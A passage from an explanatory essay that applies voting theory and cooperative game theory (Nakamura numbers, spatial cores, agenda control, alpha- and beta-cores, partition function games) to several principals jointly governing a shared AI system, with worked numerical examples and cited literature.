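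Suppose n principals have one vote each and q votes win. A winning coalition leaves out at most n − q principals. Winning coalitions have no common member only if each principal is missing from at least one of them, so k winning coalitions can have no common member exactly when k(n − q) is at least n. The Nakamura number is the smallest such k, which is n/(n − q), rounded up.

| Votes needed | n/(n − q) | Nakamura number |
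|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 51 of 100 | 2.04 | 3 |
| 67 of 100 | 3.03 | 4 |
| 75 of 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 of 100 | – | infinite |

*Computability of simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2007) states Nakamura's theorem for all preferences without cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The core is non-empty for all such acyclic preferences if and only if the number of policies is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number. *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) gives a short proof, which goes roughly as follows.

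Suppose the core is empty, so every policy loses to some other policy. Then from any starting policy, we can keep moving to one that beats the current policy. Because the list of policies is finite, this path must eventually return to a policy it has already visited, which gives a cycle. At each step of the cycle, some winning coalition prefers the new policy to the previous one. If the cycle has fewer steps than the Nakamura number, these coalitions have a member in common, and that principal prefers each policy to the one before it, all the way around the cycle. We assumed that nobody has such preferences, so the core cannot be empty.

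If there are as many policies as the Nakamura number, we can build a cycle. Suppose 75 of 100 votes win, and four blocs of 25 rank policies A to D like this:

| Bloc | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 4 | D, A, B, C |

Only bloc 2 prefers B to A, so A beats B by 75 to 25. By the same margin B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so every policy loses to another. We can build a cycle like this for any other rule by taking a smallest set of winning coalitions with no common member and assigning each coalition one step of the cycle. Each principal is missing from at least one of these coalitions, and ranks the policies in cycle order, starting with the one that loses in that coalition's step. If there are extra policies, everyone ranks them last.

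One more vote would prevent the cycle. If the rule requires 76 votes, the Nakamura number is 5, and no four policies can cycle.

Freixas and Kurz prove that when principals have unequal numbers of votes, the same formula, with total votes in place of n, gives a lower bound on the Nakamura number. The actual number can be much higher. Suppose three firms hold 40%, 30% and 30% of the votes, and a coalition needs 70% to win. The formula gives 4, but the two smaller firms have only 60% between them, so the largest firm has a veto and the Nakamura number is infinite.

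If nobody has a veto, the Nakamura number is at most one more than the size of the smallest winning coalition. For each member of that coalition, some winning coalition leaves that member out, so these coalitions and the smallest one have no member in common. For example, if a panel of five trustees can set an AI's policy and nobody has a veto, the number is at most 6, even if thousands of other principals also have votes.

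An AI usually has far more possible policies than these numbers allow. Three yes-or-no decisions give eight combinations, and with 100 voters a rule must require at least 88 votes to guarantee that one of them is stable. Ten such decisions give 1,024 combinations, and only unanimity guarantees a stable one.

### Policies as points in a space

Principals can get a better guarantee if policies vary by degree and nearby policies have similar effects. We can then describe each policy as a point in a space with one dimension per question, such as how cautious the AI should be, how strictly it should protect privacy and how much weight it should give to outsiders' welfare.

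The guarantee requires *convex* preferences, which Shapley also assumed for traders. Someone with convex preferences never ranks a policy between two others below the less preferred of the two. This rules out, for example, a company that would accept either a very cautious model or a very bold one but nothing in between.

Greenberg (1979) proved in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* that, when the set of possible policies is bounded, closed and convex and has m dimensions, a stable policy exists for all continuous, convex preferences if and only if the rule requires more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. The rule must therefore require more than half the votes in one dimension, more than two thirds in two, and more than three quarters in three, as in the example of caution, privacy and outsiders' welfare.

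Schofield's *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* (1984) shows that, under any rule without veto players, a stable policy exists if preferences are convex and the number of dimensions is at most the Nakamura number minus 2. His *The Geometry of Voting* (1983), which acknowledges unpublished work by Jeff Strnad, shows that the guarantee fails with even one more dimension. Some preferences then leave the core empty, and it stays empty if they change slightly.

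The limit is easiest to see when each principal has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. A winning coalition blocks any policy outside the convex hull of its members' ideal points (the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them), because moving to the nearest point in the hull brings every member closer to their ideal. If the policy is already in the hull, no move brings all the members closer. The core is therefore the set of policies that lie in the hull of every winning coalition.

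By Helly's theorem, convex regions in m dimensions all share a point if every m + 1 of them do. If there are fewer winning coalitions in a group than the Nakamura number, they have a common member, whose ideal point lies inside all their bands. So if m + 1 is less than the Nakamura number, every m + 1 bands share a point, which means all the bands do and the core is non-empty.

Lotteries do not raise the limit on the number of policies. The possible divisions of an AI's time among T policies have T − 1 dimensions, so guaranteeing a nonempty core again requires T to be smaller than the Nakamura number. That guarantee failed in the earlier example, where any two of three principals could divide the AI's time among three projects, because T and the Nakamura number were both 3.

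A small group of principals may have little choice but to require unanimity. If all but one of n principals must agree, the Nakamura number is n and the rule guarantees a nonempty core in up to n − 2 dimensions. Five firms that require four votes can therefore settle three questions at once, but three firms that require two votes can settle only one.

### Three principals at the corners of a triangle

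Suppose three principals vote on how cautious an AI should be and how strictly it should protect privacy, and any two of them can set the policy. Their ideal points form a triangle with sides of length 10, and each prefers policies closer to its own ideal point.

The centre of the triangle is 5.8 from every corner, but principals 1 and 2 both prefer the midpoint of the side between them, which is 5 from each. That midpoint loses in turn, because principals 2 and 3 both prefer the point nearest to it on the side between them. Moving there brings principal 2 from 5 to 2.5 and principal 3 from 8.7 to 7.5.

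If a policy is off a given side of the triangle, the two principals at the ends of that side both gain by moving to the nearest point on it. No point lies on all three sides, so every policy loses to another.

The principals can also vote their way out of the triangle. Suppose each new proposal is almost the mirror image of the current policy in one of the sides. The exact mirror image would be just as far from the two corners of that side as the current policy is, so a proposal that stops slightly short is slightly closer to both. Starting from the centre, four votes could go like this, with gains too small to show in the table:

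| Policy | Votes in favour | Distance from 1 | Distance from 2 | Distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | – | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| After vote 1 | 1 and 2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| After vote 2 | 2 and 3 | 15.3 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| After vote 3 | 1 and 3 | 15.3 | 20.8 | 11.5 |
| After vote 4 | 1 and 2 | 15.3 | 20.8 | 25.2 |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, yet every principal ends up much further from its ideal than it was at the start.

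### When a majority winner exists

Some preferences do leave a stable policy under majority rule. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of voters, this generally requires the stable policy to be one voter's ideal point and the other voters to form pairs that pull in exactly opposite directions from it. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended this condition to a continuous population. For any range of directions, the share of people who want to move in those directions must equal the share who want to move in the opposite ones. Slutsky (1979), in *Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting*, generalised Plott's work to rules that require other shares of the vote.

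An example with five principals shows how fragile the symmetry is. Four of them have ideal points 4 units to the left, right, top and bottom of a centre, and the fifth has its ideal point at the centre. A move needs three votes to pass. Any move from the centre is worse for the fifth principal and better for at most one principal in each opposite pair, so it gets at most two votes and the centre is stable.

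Now suppose the fifth principal's ideal point shifts by 0.01 to the right and 0.01 upward. Three principals now prefer a small step in that direction to staying at the centre, so the centre loses. No other policy is stable either. With an odd number of voters, a stable policy must lie on every *median line*, which is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The horizontal and vertical lines through the centre are both median lines, and they cross only there. A diagonal median line through the fifth principal's new ideal point misses the centre, so no policy lies on all three lines.

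A stable policy can be more robust when the number of voters is even. Suppose four principals have ideal points at the corners of a square, and three votes win. The point where the diagonals cross is stable, and a small shift in any corner moves it only slightly. However, the principals may not be able to reach it in one vote. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) notes that with an even number of voters, if a single stable policy lies in the interior of the space, there is always some other policy from which no majority would move to it. In the square, a policy slightly above the centre is closer to the top two corners, so a vote to return to the centre ties 2–2. The principals can still reach the centre in two votes by first moving diagonally.

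Higher thresholds make such stable points less fragile. With smooth, strictly convex preferences, a principal's ideal point can remain stable after small changes in everyone's preferences if the space has at most 2q − n dimensions, but not if it has more. *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (Saari, 1997) proved this, correcting an error that Jeffrey Banks had found in earlier proofs.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Dimensions in which the core is never empty | Dimensions in which an ideal point can stay stable after small changes |
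|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 2 |
| 67 | 2 | 34 |
| 75 | 2 | 50 |
| 90 | 8 | 80 |

Between the two limits, whether a stable policy exists depends on the preferences. With 67 votes and ten dimensions, for example, some groups have a stable policy and others do not.

If q principals support a policy and the other n − q oppose it, the opponents must win over 2q − n supporters to replace it. Saari illustrates this with papal elections. When a simple majority of cardinals was enough, rival popes sometimes fought for power. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council introduced a two-thirds rule, so a challenger had to persuade half of the pope's original supporters to switch.

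### How far an agenda can wander

The path out of the triangle illustrates a general result. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) proves that when majority rule has no stable policy, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including policies that everyone dislikes. The theorem assumes only that utilities are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. It extends to every *strong* voting rule, in which one side of any split always wins.

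This could give great power to whoever decides what to put to a vote. If the company that runs a shared AI writes the proposals, it could in theory lead the other principals step by step to the policy it wants.

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the conditions an agenda setter would need to control the outcome. The setter must know every voter's preferences and be able to make unlimited proposals, however extreme. Voters must support even tiny improvements and not look ahead to later votes.

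Feld and colleagues also measure how quickly votes can move the policy outward, using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. If the yolk has radius r, one vote can move the policy at most 2r further from the yolk's centre. In the triangle, r is 2.9, so each vote can move the policy up to 5.8 further out. In the example with five principals, r is less than 0.01 after the small shift, so it would take more than 250 votes to move the policy as far out as the other four ideal points.

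The setter can move inward more easily, reaching any policy closer to the yolk's centre in at most two votes. Procedural rules can limit the setter further. If the current policy must take part in the final vote, as parliamentary rules often require, the outcome has to beat it directly, and so can be at most 2r further from the yolk's centre than the current policy, no matter how many votes came before.

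### Why real committees look calmer

Real votes seem much more stable than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. In Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), five-member committees chose points on a plane, and each member earned more money the closer the chosen point was to their ideal point. The core predicted the results better than the other theories tested. When the experimenters removed the core by slightly shifting one member's ideal point, the choices still clustered near the middle.

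But a core may not be what makes committees stable. McKelvey and Ordeshook's *Experiments on the Core* (1981) reports further experiments in which committees' choices did not depend only on whether a core existed. In a later experiment, committees voted for 20 rounds, and outcomes changed more when members' ideal points were farther apart, with or without a core.

Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, notes that large, arbitrary swings in policy are also rare in politics. The usual explanation is that strategic voters avoid any policy that some alternative *covers*. An alternative covers a policy if it beats both that policy and everything that policy beats. The policies that remain tend to be central, because the centre of the yolk covers any policy more than 4r away from it. Sauermann argues that this explanation is incomplete because it leaves out voters' concern for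 one another.

These findings are good evidence against treating McKelvey's theorem as a forecast, since it establishes only that a path exists. They may be less reassuring for a shared AI, whose principals could be firms or states with a lot at stake and little concern for one another. The principals could also use AI to search for proposals that would win the next vote. Paths that are too long or obscure for a human committee to find might then become practical.

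### Voting on one question at a time

Another explanation for stability is that legislatures rarely vote on everything at once. According to a summary of Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), voters in his model decide one dimension at a time. Political scientists call the result a *structure-induced equilibrium* because it depends on the procedure as well as preferences.

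In the triangle, principal 1 is at (0, 0), principal 2 at (10, 0) and principal 3 at (5, 8.7), where the first number is caution and the second is privacy. If they vote on each number separately, the median wins each vote and the result is (5, 0). No majority wants to change either number by itself.

However, principals 2 and 3 would leave this midpoint if they could change both numbers together. They have enough votes to win, so the procedure lasts only if they cannot easily vote to abandon it. The result also depends on how the questions are defined. Rotating the axes by 120 degrees would move the outcome to the midpoint of a different side, so the principal who drafts the questions may be able to decide which pair does well.

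### The price of a supermajority

The principals could instead raise the voting threshold until a stable policy must exist. But Freixas and Kurz show that, without a veto player, the Nakamura number can be above 3 only if the principals can deadlock by splitting into two sides that both lose.

Suppose that whenever the principals split into two sides, one side wins, and that no one has a veto. Take a winning coalition that would lose if any member left, and a second winning coalition that excludes one of those members. The principals in both coalitions cannot win on their own, so everyone else wins. These three winning coalitions have no common member, so the Nakamura number is at most 3. A rule that guarantees a stable choice among three or more policies must therefore either allow deadlock or give someone a veto.

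During a deadlock, the current policy stays in place. Suppose the rule requires 75 of 100 votes, and 70 principals want a shared AI to protect privacy more strictly. They cannot change the policy, and it is in the core even though most principals would prefer another. Higher thresholds enlarge the core partly by making bad policies harder to remove.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that a higher voting threshold lowers the costs a winning coalition can impose on everyone else but raises the costs of reaching a decision, and that the best rule minimises the sum of these costs. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, let groups in a laboratory choose their own voting rules and report results consistent with the theory.

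Because of this trade-off, different decisions about an AI may call for different thresholds. A high threshold makes sense for changes that could badly hurt a minority, such as changes to how the AI uses private data. It is riskier for safety fixes, because if a fix needs 75 votes out of 100, 26 principals could keep a dangerous behaviour in place.

The principals can also choose what happens when no proposal wins. If the old policy continues, those who like it have little reason to compromise. If the AI stops work on the disputed task until 75 principals agree, those who depend most on that task face the most pressure to give way.

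## Breakaway coalitions and the response of outsiders

A winning coalition in a vote sets one policy for everybody, but principals who leave to build a rival AI control only the rival, so their payoff may depend on what the others do next. Those who stay, whom game theorists call *outsiders*, could cut off shared data, lower their prices or adopt an incompatible technical standard. Countries that pollute one another face a similar problem. Chander and Tulkens point out in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* that we cannot define the core there without specifying how countries outside a coalition behave.

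### One plan or many

Aumann's two ways of working out what a coalition can achieve differ in what its members must know about the outsiders' response.

- A coalition *alpha-blocks* an arrangement if it has one plan that makes every member better off, whatever the outsiders do.
- A coalition *beta-blocks* an arrangement if, for every response the outsiders could make, it has some plan that makes every member better off. The plan can be different for each response.

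The *alpha-core* contains the arrangements that no coalition alpha-blocks, and the *beta-core* contains those that no coalition beta-blocks. The alpha test works as if the leavers had to commit to a plan before the outsiders chose their response, while the beta test works as if the outsiders had to commit first.

The beta-core lies inside the alpha-core. If a coalition has one plan that works against every response, it can use that plan against each one. Every alpha-block is therefore also a beta-block, so an arrangement that no coalition can beta-block cannot be alpha-blocked either.

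### Choosing a technical standard

Suppose principals 1, 2 and 3 share an AI that gives principals 1 and 2 a payoff of 0.5 each. These two consider leaving together to build a rival, while principal 3 would keep the original system. Each system must use technical standard X or Y. The leavers get 1 each if the standards match, because the systems can then exchange data, and 0 each otherwise.

Whether the leavers commit to X or Y, principal 3 can choose the other. No single plan guarantees them more than 0, so they do not alpha-block. But they can get 1 each by copying whichever option principal 3 chooses, so they beta-block.

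This gap disappears if both sides can choose at random. The leavers can toss a coin, which gives them an average of 0.5 whatever principal 3 does, as long as principal 3 cannot see the result before choosing. Principal 3 can also toss a coin, which holds the leavers to an average of 0.5 whatever they do. The leavers can therefore secure exactly 0.5 under either test, which is no better than staying, so they do not block. If the shared AI gave them only 0.4 each, they would block under both tests.

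By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, when two sides compete over a single number and can choose at random, it does not matter which side commits first. The two leavers always get the same payoff here, so only one number is at stake. A principal who leaves alone also has only one payoff at stake, so when both sides can choose at random, the order of commitment can matter only for coalitions of two or more.

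### A gap that random choice does not close

Aumann gave an example in which the gap remains. In a version of it with 1 added to each payoff, the rival and principal 3's system each use data format A or B. Principal 1 gains 1 from each system that uses A, and principal 2 gains 1 from each that uses B.

| | Principal 3 uses A | Principal 3 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Rival uses A | 2 for principal 1, 0 for principal 2 | 1 each |
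| Rival uses B | 1 each | 0 for principal 1, 2 for principal 2 |

Suppose the shared AI gives principals 1 and 2 a payoff of 0.8 each. If they know what principal 3 will do, they can use the format principal 3 doesn't use and get 1 each. If principal 3 chooses at random, they can use B with the same probability that principal 3 uses A and again average 1 each, so they beta-block this outcome.

But principals 1 and 2 cannot alpha-block. Suppose the rival uses A with probability p. If principal 3 uses A, principal 2 gets 1 − p, and if principal 3 uses B, principal 1 gets p. These payoffs add up to 1, so at least one is at most 0.5, and principal 3 can always push one of the leavers below 0.8.

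The minimax theorem does not make the two tests agree here because both leavers need high utility at once. If they could pay each other, only their total utility would matter. That total is always 2, so whoever got more could compensate the other, and they would block under both tests. The tests differ here only because utility is not transferable.

### When nobody responds

Leavers might instead assume that the outsiders will carry on as before. An arrangement is a *strong equilibrium* if no coalition can make all its members better off while everyone else's actions stay the same. In the standards example, if principal 3 uses X and will keep using it, the leavers can get 1 each by adopting X, even if everyone is allowed to choose at random. The table shows what each leaver can count on under each assumption.

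| Assumption | Without random choice | With random choice |
|---|---|---|
| One plan against every response (alpha) | 0 | 0.5 |
| A plan for each response (beta) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Principal 3 keeps using X | 1 | 1 |

A coalition that beta-blocks an outcome has a reply to each strategy outsiders might choose that makes all its members better off, including when outsiders keep their current strategies. No coalition can gain in this way at a strong equilibrium, so the payoffs of every strong equilibrium lie in the beta-core.

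In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023) consider it implausible that outsiders who can cooperate would not respond to a breakaway coalition. Kóczy notes in *The Core in Normal Form Games* that some theorists defend the assumption of no response by supposing that everyone moves at the same time, but objects that nobody can leave a collective agreement unnoticed.

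Strong equilibrium makes more sense if the principals face the same situation repeatedly, because anyone considering leaving must then take later retaliation into account. Aumann proved that the beta-core payoffs of a finite game are exactly the strong equilibrium payoffs of the same game repeated forever, when players care about their long-run average payoffs.

The example with data formats shows why repetition leads to the beta-core instead of the alpha-core. Suppose both sides choose a format every year. The leavers can use A whenever their totals so far are equal, and B whenever principal 1 is ahead. Whatever principal 3 does, principal 1 then never falls behind and is never more than 2 ahead, so both leavers' averages approach 1. This is above the 0.8 they would get by staying, although no plan for a single year could guarantee it.

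### Why the alpha-core is often non-empty

Scarf (1971), in *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution*, proved that a broad class of games has a non-empty alpha-core. Song and Guo (2022), in *On Existence of α-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players*, state the conditions. Each of finitely many players chooses from a compact, convex set, and each player's payoff is continuous and quasi-concave in everyone's choices taken together. As with Shapley's traders, quasi-concavity means that an average of two options is never worse than both.

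The theorem follows from Scarf's earlier result on balanced games. With three principals, for example, each pair may have a plan that guarantees its members at least their payoffs in some vector x, whatever the third does. The game is then balanced only if all three together can also provide x.

To provide it, each principal can choose the average of its parts in its two pairs' plans. For principal 1, the resulting joint choice is exactly halfway between two combinations:

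- Principals 1 and 2 carry out their plan, and principal 3 plays its part in the plan it has with principal 2.
- Principals 1 and 3 carry out their plan, and principal 2 plays its part in the plan it has with principal 3.

In both combinations, principal 1 belongs to a pair that carries out its plan, so it gets at least x₁ whatever the remaining principal does. By quasi-concavity, it also gets at least x₁ from the average. The same argument works for principals 2 and 3, and weighted averages extend it to every balanced family. The game is therefore balanced, and its alpha-core is non-empty.

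Majority voting does not meet these conditions, because changing one vote can change the whole policy. In the last section's triangle example, any two principals could set the policy no matter what the third did, so even the alpha-core was empty.

The alpha-core can also be non-empty without quasi-concavity. Gutierrez and colleagues study software agents that each either achieve a goal or fail, and show that the alpha-core of their games is never empty. The argument can start from any outcome. If a group of failing agents has a plan that guarantees all their goals, they carry it out. If another group then has such a plan, it must consist of agents who are still failing, so both groups can carry out their plans at once. Each step adds agents whose success is guaranteed, so the process must end at an outcome that no group can block.

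### An empty beta-core

The beta-core can be empty even when Scarf's conditions hold. Suppose the three principals in the triangle example supply training data instead of voting. Each can move the AI's policy up to 10 units in any direction from the centre, and the three movements add up. Their ideal policies are still the triangle's corners, 10 units apart, and there are no random choices. Payoffs that fall with distance from the ideal policy are continuous and quasi-concave, so the alpha-core is non-empty.

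The alpha-core contains the whole triangle. An outsider can move the policy 10 units directly away from one member's ideal, so no coalition of one or two principals can guarantee all its members a distance of less than 10. Every point in the triangle is within 10 units of each corner, so no such coalition has reason to leave. The three principals together also cannot replace a point in the triangle with one that is better for all of them.

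Under the beta test, principals 1 and 2 know how principal 3 will move the policy. Together they can move it up to 20 units, enough to cancel principal 3's movement and then put the policy anywhere in the triangle. The same holds for the other pairs. As under majority voting, every policy can therefore be upset by some pair, so the beta-core is empty. The averaging argument fails because each pair's plan now depends on what the third principal does, so the principals have no fixed parts to average.

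Neither core is helpful here, because the alpha-core allows even a policy that gives one principal everything it wants, while the beta-core rules out every policy.

### Principals who cannot rank every option

Scarf assumed that each player has a utility function, which ranks every pair of options. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis drop this assumption in the December 2025 version of *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*. One of their applications covers a principal that is itself a group. Suppose a company prefers one policy to another only if at least two thirds of its board, including the chair, prefer it. With a three-person board, the company might prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A. Their theorem covers this kind of rule as long as at least one person's approval is always necessary.

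The theorem also applies to a principal that has several probability estimates and prefers one policy to another only if it is better under all of them. A state whose advisers disagree about how likely an AI is to fail might choose this way. It would leave many pairs of policies unranked, but the alpha-core would still be non-empty if the theorem's other conditions held.

Principals may also want to choose at random among an AI's infinitely many policies. Kajii extended Scarf's theorem to incomplete preferences in 1992, but his proof needed a technical assumption that often fails when strategies have infinitely many dimensions. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis remove this assumption. Their theorem still requires balancedness, meaning that any weighted average of plans feasible for a balanced family of coalitions must be feasible for all the principals together.

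They also show that a smaller core is non-empty. The usual alpha test can let outsiders respond in physically impossible ways. In their example, restated here for computing power, three firms have one unit each, and each firm's payoff is its own computing power minus that of its better-equipped rival. A division of (0, 1.5, 1.5) gives firm 1 a payoff of −1.5.

Firm 1 could leave with its own unit. The usual test lets each rival respond by using 3 units, although only 3 exist in total. Firm 1 would then get 1 − 3 = −2, so it does not leave. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis instead limit each outsider to what it could get by joining some coalition smaller than the whole group, which is at most 2 units. Firm 1 is then guaranteed at least −1, so it leaves. An equal division of (1, 1, 1) passes this stricter test.

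Their test still allows some responses that could not happen together. For example, an outsider might get its 2 units only by recruiting a member of the breakaway coalition. Yannelis had earlier proposed limiting outsiders to what they could achieve together using only their own resources. However, *An Exchange Economy Can Have an Empty Alpha-Core* (Holly, 1994) gives examples with three traders in which no allocation survives Yannelis's test.

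### Would those who stay punish the leavers?

The worst-case assumption goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used it in 1944 to define what a coalition can secure. It is natural in a zero-sum game, where outsiders gain whatever the leavers lose. Principals who share an AI usually have some interests in common, so outsiders can hurt themselves by punishing leavers.

In the standards example, suppose principal 3 gets 0.5 from the shared AI. After the split, it gets 1 if the standards match and 0 if they do not. Gutierrez and colleagues propose a variant of the core in which leavers consider only responses that make the outsiders no worse off than before. Matching is the only such response here, so the leavers can choose X and expect 1 each. If principal 3 instead gains from locking out a rival, the threat of a mismatch is credible.

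Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, see no reason why outsiders should act in a "bloodthirsty fashion". They illustrate this with a market of two firms. Suppose two companies sell access to similar AI models at no cost to themselves, and the price is 12 minus the total amount sold. Together they earn the most, 36, by selling 6 units at a price of 6. If they split this into quotas of 5.5 and 0.5, they earn 33 and 3.

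This lopsided agreement is in the alpha-core because, if the smaller seller broke it, the larger one could sell 12 units and drive the price to 0. It is in the beta-core too, because no reply to a sale of 12 units earns anything. But selling 12 units would also eliminate the larger seller's own profit. If each firm did what was best for itself after the talks failed, each would sell 4 units and earn 16. The smaller seller should therefore refuse any agreement that gives it less than 16.

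Assuming that outsiders do not respond creates the opposite problem. If the firms agree to sell 3 units each, they earn 18 each. A firm that expects the other to keep selling 3 can sell 4.5 and earn 20.25. The only profitable arrangement that neither firm would break alone is selling 4 each, but both would earn more by moving together to 3 each, so no strong equilibrium exists.

According to *Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011), Zhao proved that markets with a few competing firms have non-empty alpha- and beta-cores. This offers only limited reassurance if some of the agreements survive because of threats that nobody would carry out. The paper suggests that a breakaway coalition should instead assign probabilities to the ways outsiders might group themselves.

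Punishment can still make sense if other principals are watching. Suppose principal 3 loses 1 unit of payoff by choosing the incompatible standard, but doing so deters other partners from leaving, which would reduce its payoff by 5. Principal 3 might then carry out the threat, especially if it expects to run shared systems for many years.

### Which assumption fits AI development

The alpha test fits best when leavers must make expensive choices that are hard to reverse, and those who stay can react afterwards. For example, a group that builds a data centre around one kind of chip may depend on a supplier that stays with the shared AI. The worst case is also more plausible if the two sides are military rivals, since each may see the other's loss as its own gain.

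The beta test fits better when leavers can easily change their plans. Software interfaces are often easier to change than data centres, and developers release new versions of their models regularly, so leavers can respond to what the others do. They may also be able to avoid the problem by supporting both standards. If this lowers each leaver's utility by 0.2, they can guarantee themselves 0.8 each, which is enough to alpha-block the shared AI, which gives them 0.5 each.

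The assumption that those who stay will not respond is most reasonable over short periods. For example, leavers might train a model in secret, or a contract might require those who stay to keep their system compatible for several years. Such a contract would protect leavers from retaliation and so make leaving more attractive, which means fewer arrangements would be stable. If the contract instead lets those who stay cut off the leavers' access, more arrangements are stable, including some that treat a weak principal badly.

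## When payoffs depend on how everyone is grouped

When a principal leaves a shared AI, those who stay might keep the system running, split into smaller alliances, or all go their own ways. The leaver may do well in one case and badly in another. *N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) gave game theorists a way to describe how the leaver's payoff depends on what the others do.

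A *partition* puts each principal in exactly one group, which may have only one member. A *partition function* gives the payoffs that a coalition S can secure in each partition π, so V(S) becomes V(S, π). Thrall and Lucas allowed side payments, which made V(S, π) a single total. Without side payments, it is a set of payoff vectors. Three principals can be partitioned in five ways and ten in 115,975 ways, so anyone who leaves a group may face many possible responses.

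### Safety that everyone enjoys

Suppose three companies jointly run an AI that does safety research, and its findings protect all three even if one leaves. The companies cannot pay one another.

| Grouping | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three together | 4 each |
| Two together, one alone | 3 each for the pair, 6 for the company alone |
| All separate | 1 each |

The company on its own gets 6 because it benefits from the pair's research and spends its own resources on something else. The pair gets less than before because two companies now bear the cost that three used to share. If they all separate, none of them does much research.

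Two companies never gain by leaving together, since each one's payoff would fall from 4 to 3. So whether (4, 4, 4) is in the core depends on what a company leaving alone expects the other two to do.

| Expectation | What the leaver expects of the other two | Leaver's payoff | Is (4, 4, 4) stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Whatever is worst for the leaver | 1 | Yes |
| Gamma | Act separately | 1 | Yes |
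| Projective | Stay in the groups they were in | 6 | No |
| Merging | Form a single group | 6 | No |
| Optimistic | Whatever is best for the leaver | 6 | No |
| Recursive | Whatever is best for themselves | 6 | No |

Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, compare all of these except the recursive expectation. They note that the optimistic core is always the smallest and the pessimistic core the largest.

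In 1997, Chander and Tulkens proposed the gamma expectation, under which each outsider acts alone and does what is best for itself. They rejected both the alpha test's worst case and the assumption that outsiders do not respond. They acknowledged that leavers generally do better if the outsiders form groups, so the gamma expectation is somewhat pessimistic.

In the example, the gamma expectation is that the remaining pair breaks up, although this cuts each member's payoff from 3 to 1. Breaking up could make sense if it brought the leaver back, since the leaver's payoff would fall from 6 to 1 and all three could return to 4. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends the gamma-core by assuming that coalitions can freely merge or split and care about their final payoffs, not their immediate ones.

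A company that leaves may also be unsure whether the other two will stay together. If it thinks they will with probability q, its expected payoff is 6q + (1 − q) = 1 + 5q. This is at most 4 when q is at most 60%, so (4, 4, 4) is stable if no company thinks the others are more than 60% likely to stay together.

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) generalises this to larger games with identical players in which outsiders gain when others merge. The paper proves that an equal split is stable if two conditions hold. First, in the three-player game, a player who leaves alone must think it sufficiently unlikely that the other two will stay together. Second, whenever the number of players rises from n to n + 1, the total payoff a coalition expects from leaving must fall to at most n/(n + 1) of its previous value.

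Their justification is that larger groups of outsiders find it harder to coordinate. This is plausible for companies with no prior agreement, but less so for a shared AI, because those who stay already have a contract and a working system.

### Working out what the others would do

Huang and Sjöström (2010), in *The Recursive Core for Non-Superadditive Games*, derive the outsiders' response instead of assuming it. A single outsider has no choice to make. Two outsiders settle on an arrangement in the core of their two-player game. These results show what three outsiders would do, and so on up to the full set of principals.

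If company 1 leaves, companies 2 and 3 can get 3 each by staying together or 1 each by separating, so they stay together. Company 1 therefore expects 6 and leaves. Any company can reason this way, whatever the current grouping. Satisfying all three would take a total of 18, but no grouping yields more than 12, so the recursive core is empty even if payments are allowed.

The projective expectation leads to a different prediction. Suppose company 1 has already left. If company 2 also leaves, it expects company 1 to remain alone, so each company would get a payoff of 1. Company 2 therefore stays with company 3, and (6, 3, 3) is stable, with company 1 free-riding on the other two.

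Huang and Sjöström's method also separates credible fears from empty ones. In one of their examples, three political parties negotiate during a financial crisis, and each gets 0 if no coalition forms. The middle and right parties could govern together but would lose a total of 1. Under the alpha test, the middle party might accept this, because it would also lose 1 if it refused and the left and right governed without it. But the left and right would lose 50 by governing together, so they would never do it, and the middle party should refuse.

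In another example, the left and right would gain 10 by governing together, and the middle party would lose 14. The middle party may instead govern with the right, even though the two would lose 10 in total, with the middle party losing 14 and the right gaining 4. The middle party accepts this because it expects to lose 14 anyway if it walks out. The right has no better offer, because the left gets 7 by staying out of that government and so would demand at least 7 of the 10 to govern with the right, leaving the right at most 3. A principal could likewise keep sharing an AI that harms it if the others would gladly build one without it.

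Sometimes the method gives no answer. Suppose one of four players leaves, and the other three can share 6 together, while any two of them can get 5. Satisfying every pair would take a total of 7.5, so the core of their game is empty and doesn't predict what they will do. The method then leaves the first player's payoff undefined, even if that player would get 5 whatever the other three did.

In *The Core of a Partition Function Game*, Kóczy fills this gap by letting the leaver assume either the best or the worst when the others have no stable outcome. Both assumptions give 5 in this example. Kóczy proves that the resulting recursive cores lie between the ordinary optimistic and pessimistic cores, which can differ widely. In his eight-player example, the optimistic core is empty and the pessimistic core excludes little except arrangements that waste payoff, while the optimistic recursive core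 selects a single grouping.

### Free riding on climate treaties

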